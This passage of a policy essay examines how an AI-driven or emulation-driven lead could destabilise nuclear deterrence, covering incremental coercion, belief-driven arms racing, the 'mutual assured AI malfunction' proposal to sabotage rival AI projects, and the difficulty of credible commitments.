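Jon Wolfsthal, who advised President Obama on nuclear policy, told the same panel that deterrence equals capability multiplied by credibility. A research lead that left a rival's nuclear weapons untouched would not reduce the rival's capability. But the rival's promises to protect its allies might become less credible if the leading country could win conventional wars quickly and with few losses.

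Conventional superiority can also make nuclear war more likely. Lieber and Press point out that a state that expects to lose a conventional war will want forces that make its threat of nuclear escalation believable, and its stronger opponent will want weapons that could destroy those forces. A state with a technological lead that only wanted to win below the nuclear threshold might therefore end up preparing a disarming strike.

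A more patient leader could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. It might first demand fishing rights, then the removal of a military base, then a change in trade policy. It could add pressure through propaganda and untraceable sabotage. Taiwan is an obvious example, because the United States could use a growing conventional lead to convince China's leaders that they would lose a war over Taiwan, then push step by step for the island's independence.

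Nobody knows which demand would trigger nuclear use, perhaps not even the rival's rulers. Their reaction could depend on domestic politics, personal pride or how much danger they thought their government was in. Suppose the leader plans ten demands and knows that exactly one will make the rival fight, but has no idea which. The first demand carries a 10 per cent chance of war. If the rival accepts the first five, the chance on the sixth has doubled to 20 per cent, even though the leader may feel safer after five successes.

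But if the leader began with serious doubts about whether the rival would ever fight, five concessions would be evidence that it would not. The leader cannot tell from the concessions alone whether the rival would never fight or is close to fighting. Better intelligence about the rival's leaders would help, and so would advice from emulations of people who know them well, but neither could reliably predict a decision those leaders had not yet made.

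Economic growth is the safest advantage, since it threatens nobody directly. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year. If two economies started at the same size and grew at 30 and 3 per cent a year, the faster one would be about ten times as large after a decade, which is a smaller gap than the present one between the United States and Russia. A thousandfold gap would take about 30 years to open, and North Korea still defies the United States despite a gap of that size.

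Emulations could make the gap grow much faster. If they let a state's economy double every four weeks, in line with Shulman's suggestion, while its rival's stayed the same size, that economy would be about a thousand times its original size after 40 weeks. By Winter-Levy's reasoning, this alone would not let the state overrule a rival that could still retaliate. But the state could then buy more interceptors and sensors than any state can afford now. It could also offer the rival's allies and scientists enough to make them change sides, so the rival might lose most of its influence without being threatened.

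### How belief alone can destabilise

A rival can act as if it were vulnerable once it believes it soon will be. Pimpale expects major powers to change their behaviour before anyone finishes the satellites and interceptors needed for a disarming strike. They may enlarge their arsenals, give themselves less time to decide whether to fire, rely more on launch on warning and interfere with each other's satellites. They may also attack the AI laboratories and chip factories behind the lead.

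What happens depends both on what the leader can do and on what the rival believes:

| | Rival believes it can be disarmed | Rival believes it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Leader can disarm it | Rival may yield, or may disperse its weapons or fire early | Threats fail, but a surprise attack has its best chance |
| Leader cannot disarm it | Arms race, high alert and sabotage, with no gain in security for either side | Ordinary deterrence |

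A state can easily develop a mistaken fear of being disarmed because, as Healey's remark about reassurance implied, it can feel disarmed long before its rival feels safe enough to attack.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that people often overestimate how well a new technology works during an early "hype period" and may later underestimate it, creating a "trust gap". Horowitz is mainly concerned with states that trust their own AI too much or too little, but states could also misjudge a rival's AI in these ways. Hype would lead a state to respond to a threat that did not exist, while a trust gap could leave it unprepared for a real one.

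Horowitz also expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. If a state fears it will have only minutes to respond, it may let software interpret warnings or pass on the order to fire, instead of keeping the slower human checks that a secure state can leave in place. Fear of a rival's AI could thus lead a state to use AI of its own in ways that start a war by accident.

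Small nuclear states may react most violently. Defense Priorities describes the worry that in a crisis they have reasons to "go early and go massively", before they lose the ability to retaliate. A larger state has more weapons, so it can wait with less risk of losing that ability.

Fear of a future capability has led governments to consider attacks before. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China carried out its first nuclear test in 1964. A state may therefore seriously consider preventive action and still decide to accept the capability it feared. The comparison is limited, however, because China was trying to gain a deterrent, while the target of a disarming strike would be about to lose one.

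Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. Under what they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, any state that sought a strategic monopoly through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by spying and covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its computing centres. Delaney divides the argument into three steps. China must expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent likely), it must then delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent), and the United States must back down (about 60 per cent). The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since raising each estimate by ten points gives 39 per cent and lowering each by ten gives 15.

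Pimpale warns that sabotage works only early on. Once the leader has trained highly capable AI or backed up its emulated scientists, destroying a computing centre would delay its research but not end it.

Both sides have a reason to reassure each other, because acting on a false belief would be dangerous. Lalwani urges governments to be careful with statements about racing to build a wonder weapon, since these could intensify nuclear competition. Chinese officials can also read predictions like Aschenbrenner's, which describe disarming China as a likely result of American success. Horowitz suggests an agreement on accidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union made for their navies in 1972.

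Limiting the lead itself would be much harder. Pimpale argues that the leading state has no reason to join a treaty that would benefit only its rival. This argument overlooks the leader's interest in not frightening a state that can still destroy it. As long as the rival has a working deterrent, both sides gain from lowering the risk of a mistaken launch.

But that interest would disappear once the leader had a decisive advantage, and the rival knows this in advance. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise the United States could make beforehand that would bind it afterwards. It could possibly build AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and prevents anyone from creating a version that would. A state that relied on emulations could similarly choose to emulate officers and scientists who would refuse to take part in a first strike. But the rival would have to trust that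 the leader had not secretly kept copies of people who would obey.
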